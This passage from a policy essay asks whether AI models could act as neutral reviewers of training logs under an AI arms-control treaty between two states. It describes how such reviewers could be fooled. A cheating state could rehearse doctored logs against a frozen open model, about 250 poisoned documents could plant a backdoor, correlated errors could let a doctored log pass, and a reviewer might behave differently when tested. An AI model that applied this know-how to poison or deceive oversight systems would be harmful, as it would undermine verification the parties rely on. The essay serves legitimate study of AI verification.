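The simplest remedy is for each state to supply a model and for both states to accept an answer only when the two models agree. If each model favoured its own state, the two would give different answers instead of a biased finding. But if they were as biased as Dubasov was on the Dogger Bank commission, their answers would differ on every serious accusation, and the review would end in deadlock as the treaty commissions did.

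Agreement between the two models would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because American and Chinese companies train their models on overlapping collections of websites, books, scientific papers and computer code. Suppose that most published accounts of large clusters report efficiencies of about 35 percent. Both models might then pass a doctored log that shows 35 percent and flag an accurate one that shows 45 percent.

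Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. So the two best models, which A and B would want to use, may be a poor check on each other.

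*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal work. Three AI models and three people scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models' scores agreed with one another far more than the people's did, but the pattern they shared differed from the human consensus.

A second reviewer catches fewer of the first one's misses if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer detects 90 percent of real breaches. If they make their mistakes independently, they both miss a breach only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If half of the breaches missed by one reviewer are also missed by the other, they both miss 5 percent of breaches (0.1 × 0.5).

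| Reviewers giving the answer | Chance that B broke the limit after "within the limit" | Chance that B complied after "over the limit" |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Two that agree, with independent mistakes | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Two that agree, with shared mistakes half the time | 5.1% | 2.9% |

A second reviewer removes almost nine tenths of the doubt about an all-clear if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, but less than half if they share mistakes. Adding a third and a fourth model would help little if they had been trained on the same material, just as extra panel members cannot find what nobody can see in a well-doctored log.

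A and B could at least estimate the overlap before relying on an AI reviewer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) sets out a way to measure how strongly the errors of several AI judges correlate and how much better a jury of them does than a single judge. The states could then pass over the two strongest models for two slightly weaker ones that make different mistakes. They could also pair a model with a check that does not depend on what the model has read, such as repeating randomly chosen parts of the training run.

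### An open model, frozen in advance

A and B could instead choose a model whose weights are public and record its digital fingerprint when they sign the agreement. Any later change to the model would change the fingerprint, so its maker could no longer influence it. Anything the maker had planted earlier would remain, but both states' experts could examine the weights for years, longer than the three successful teams in the Anthropic experiment did.

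The states would also want the training data, which most developers of open models keep private. A few publish it, including the Allen Institute for AI, which made one of the small models that Duddu and He tested. The states would probably have to accept a less capable reviewer to get one they could examine fully.

Using an open model also makes cheating easier. Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy can use it to prepare misleading inputs in private. B could test altered logs on its own copy before a dispute and submit only a version that had passed. The American Arbitration Association already offers a similar tool for honest purposes, a simulator that shows one party how its case might turn out. This may encourage a settlement in a construction dispute, but in an arms dispute such a tool would let the accused state rehearse its case before the review.

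The states could make rehearsal harder by freezing ten models and drawing one by lot after both sides had loaded their evidence. B would then need logs that could deceive most of the ten, though the mistakes models share would make this easier. Records that B had fingerprinted before the dispute would be a better protection, since B could no longer rewrite them to suit the reviewer.

A frozen model would also become outdated. If the agreement lasted ten years, the reviewer would eventually be judging evidence about systems far more advanced than itself. The states could replace it every two years, but they would have to repeat the whole examination each time, and either state could delay a replacement it did not like.

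### A jointly built model

Engineers from both states could train a reviewer together, so neither would have to trust a company from the other side. They would agree on the code, watch each other run it, and each contribute part of the training data. This arrangement comes closest to the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil.

The reviewer's training data would be the weak point. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden response in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly rose as the models and their training data grew. The planted response only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtle preference for one country might be harder to plant. Still, neither side could read millions of documents closely enough to rule out 250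 malicious ones.

Each side could limit this risk by contributing only documents that had been public for years, or by letting the other side reject any document without giving a reason. Joint training would also require A's and B's engineers to share methods. The side that was ahead would hold back its best ones, so the joint model would probably be weaker than either state's own. If relations collapsed halfway through, as they did between the United States and Russia over New START, the two states would have no reviewer.

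### Practice cases with known answers

A and B could test whichever model they chose on cases they had made up. Each state would prepare training logs from runs whose true size it knew, alter some of them, and see whether the reviewer could tell which ones had been altered. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a similar test of AI judges. The judge compares a verified record of an AI system's work with versions that contain planted failures, and should pick the verified one. The researchers also swap the order of the records, because some models tend to favour whichever comes first.

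A reviewer with a true error rate of 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 test cases without a mistake. A perfect score on 300 cases therefore gives reasonable confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, but only for cases like those in the test. There is almost never even this much evidence about a human panel's accuracy. The admirals on the Dogger Bank commission, for example, served without first being tested on practice incidents.

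The practice cases would contain only tricks their writers had thought of. A might also hold back its best ideas, because B could learn how to doctor a log from any trick A put into a test. A neutral appointing authority could collect cases from both sides in confidence and show the states only the scores.

Mixing the real case with practice cases would reduce the risk that the reviewer behaves differently when tested. The reviewer could receive 50 files in random order, only one of them real, and its score on the other 49 would show how well it was working that day. The practice files would have to be as detailed and messy as the logs of a real run lasting months. Only B's developer knows what such logs look like, so B would have to help make the files, and it might leave some detail that revealed which one was real.

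### Sorting the evidence for human members

AI could also help human panel members without deciding anything. Suppose B's engineers wrote 50,000 log entries during the disputed run. A's model and B's model could each pick the 500 most important entries, and three neutral members would read at most 1,000 entries, or 2 percent of the total, on the developer's premises.

This arrangement makes good use of two partisan models. A's model would look for signs of a breach and B's for innocent explanations, and the members would see both selections. An important entry would reach them if either model picked it. The members could check every selected entry themselves, so they wouldn't need to trust either model's conclusions. They would need to trust only that the two models together had not missed anything vital, and they could test that by reading a few hundred more entries chosen at random.

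Outsiders would still read the secrets of B's developer, though far fewer of them. The developer might object that the 1,000 most important entries would contain nearly everything worth stealing. Someone would also still have to match the intercepted message to the logs.

### Whether to let an AI decide

Supporters of an AI reviewer can argue that the alternatives have worked badly. A and B may never find three people whom both would let read the logs, let alone someone who could see all three pieces of evidence. An AI reviewer has no career to protect at home, and its operators can erase its memory of the case. The states can test it on hundreds of cases and swap the countries' names to check for bias. Even a reviewer that was wrong 10 percent of the time could be better than an attack based on unexamined intelligence, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would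 permit.

The best argument against an AI reviewer is that the state most able to cheat would also be the most able to fool it. A state that has broken a limit on AI probably has excellent AI researchers, and some of them could spend years studying the frozen model. If they found a weakness, their rival would have no way of knowing. Human experts can be deceived too, but they can ask an unexpected question, change their minds or publish a dissent that warns everyone else. The AI reviewer would release a single answer and its notes would then be deleted, so if the losing government called it rigged, nobody could show the public otherwise.

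That argument is persuasive against letting an AI reviewer make the final finding, at least until outsiders can detect hidden preferences more reliably. It is weaker against using the reviewer's answer to decide whether to investigate further. A and B could agree that an answer of "over the limit" would automatically trigger a challenge inspection of B's data centre, with no vote that would let B block it. If the reviewer wrongly found a breach in 5 percent of innocent cases, 40 reviews of innocent cases would lead to about two unnecessary inspections. A wrong answer of "within the limit" would do more harm, so A should keep its right to request an inspection based on other evidence.
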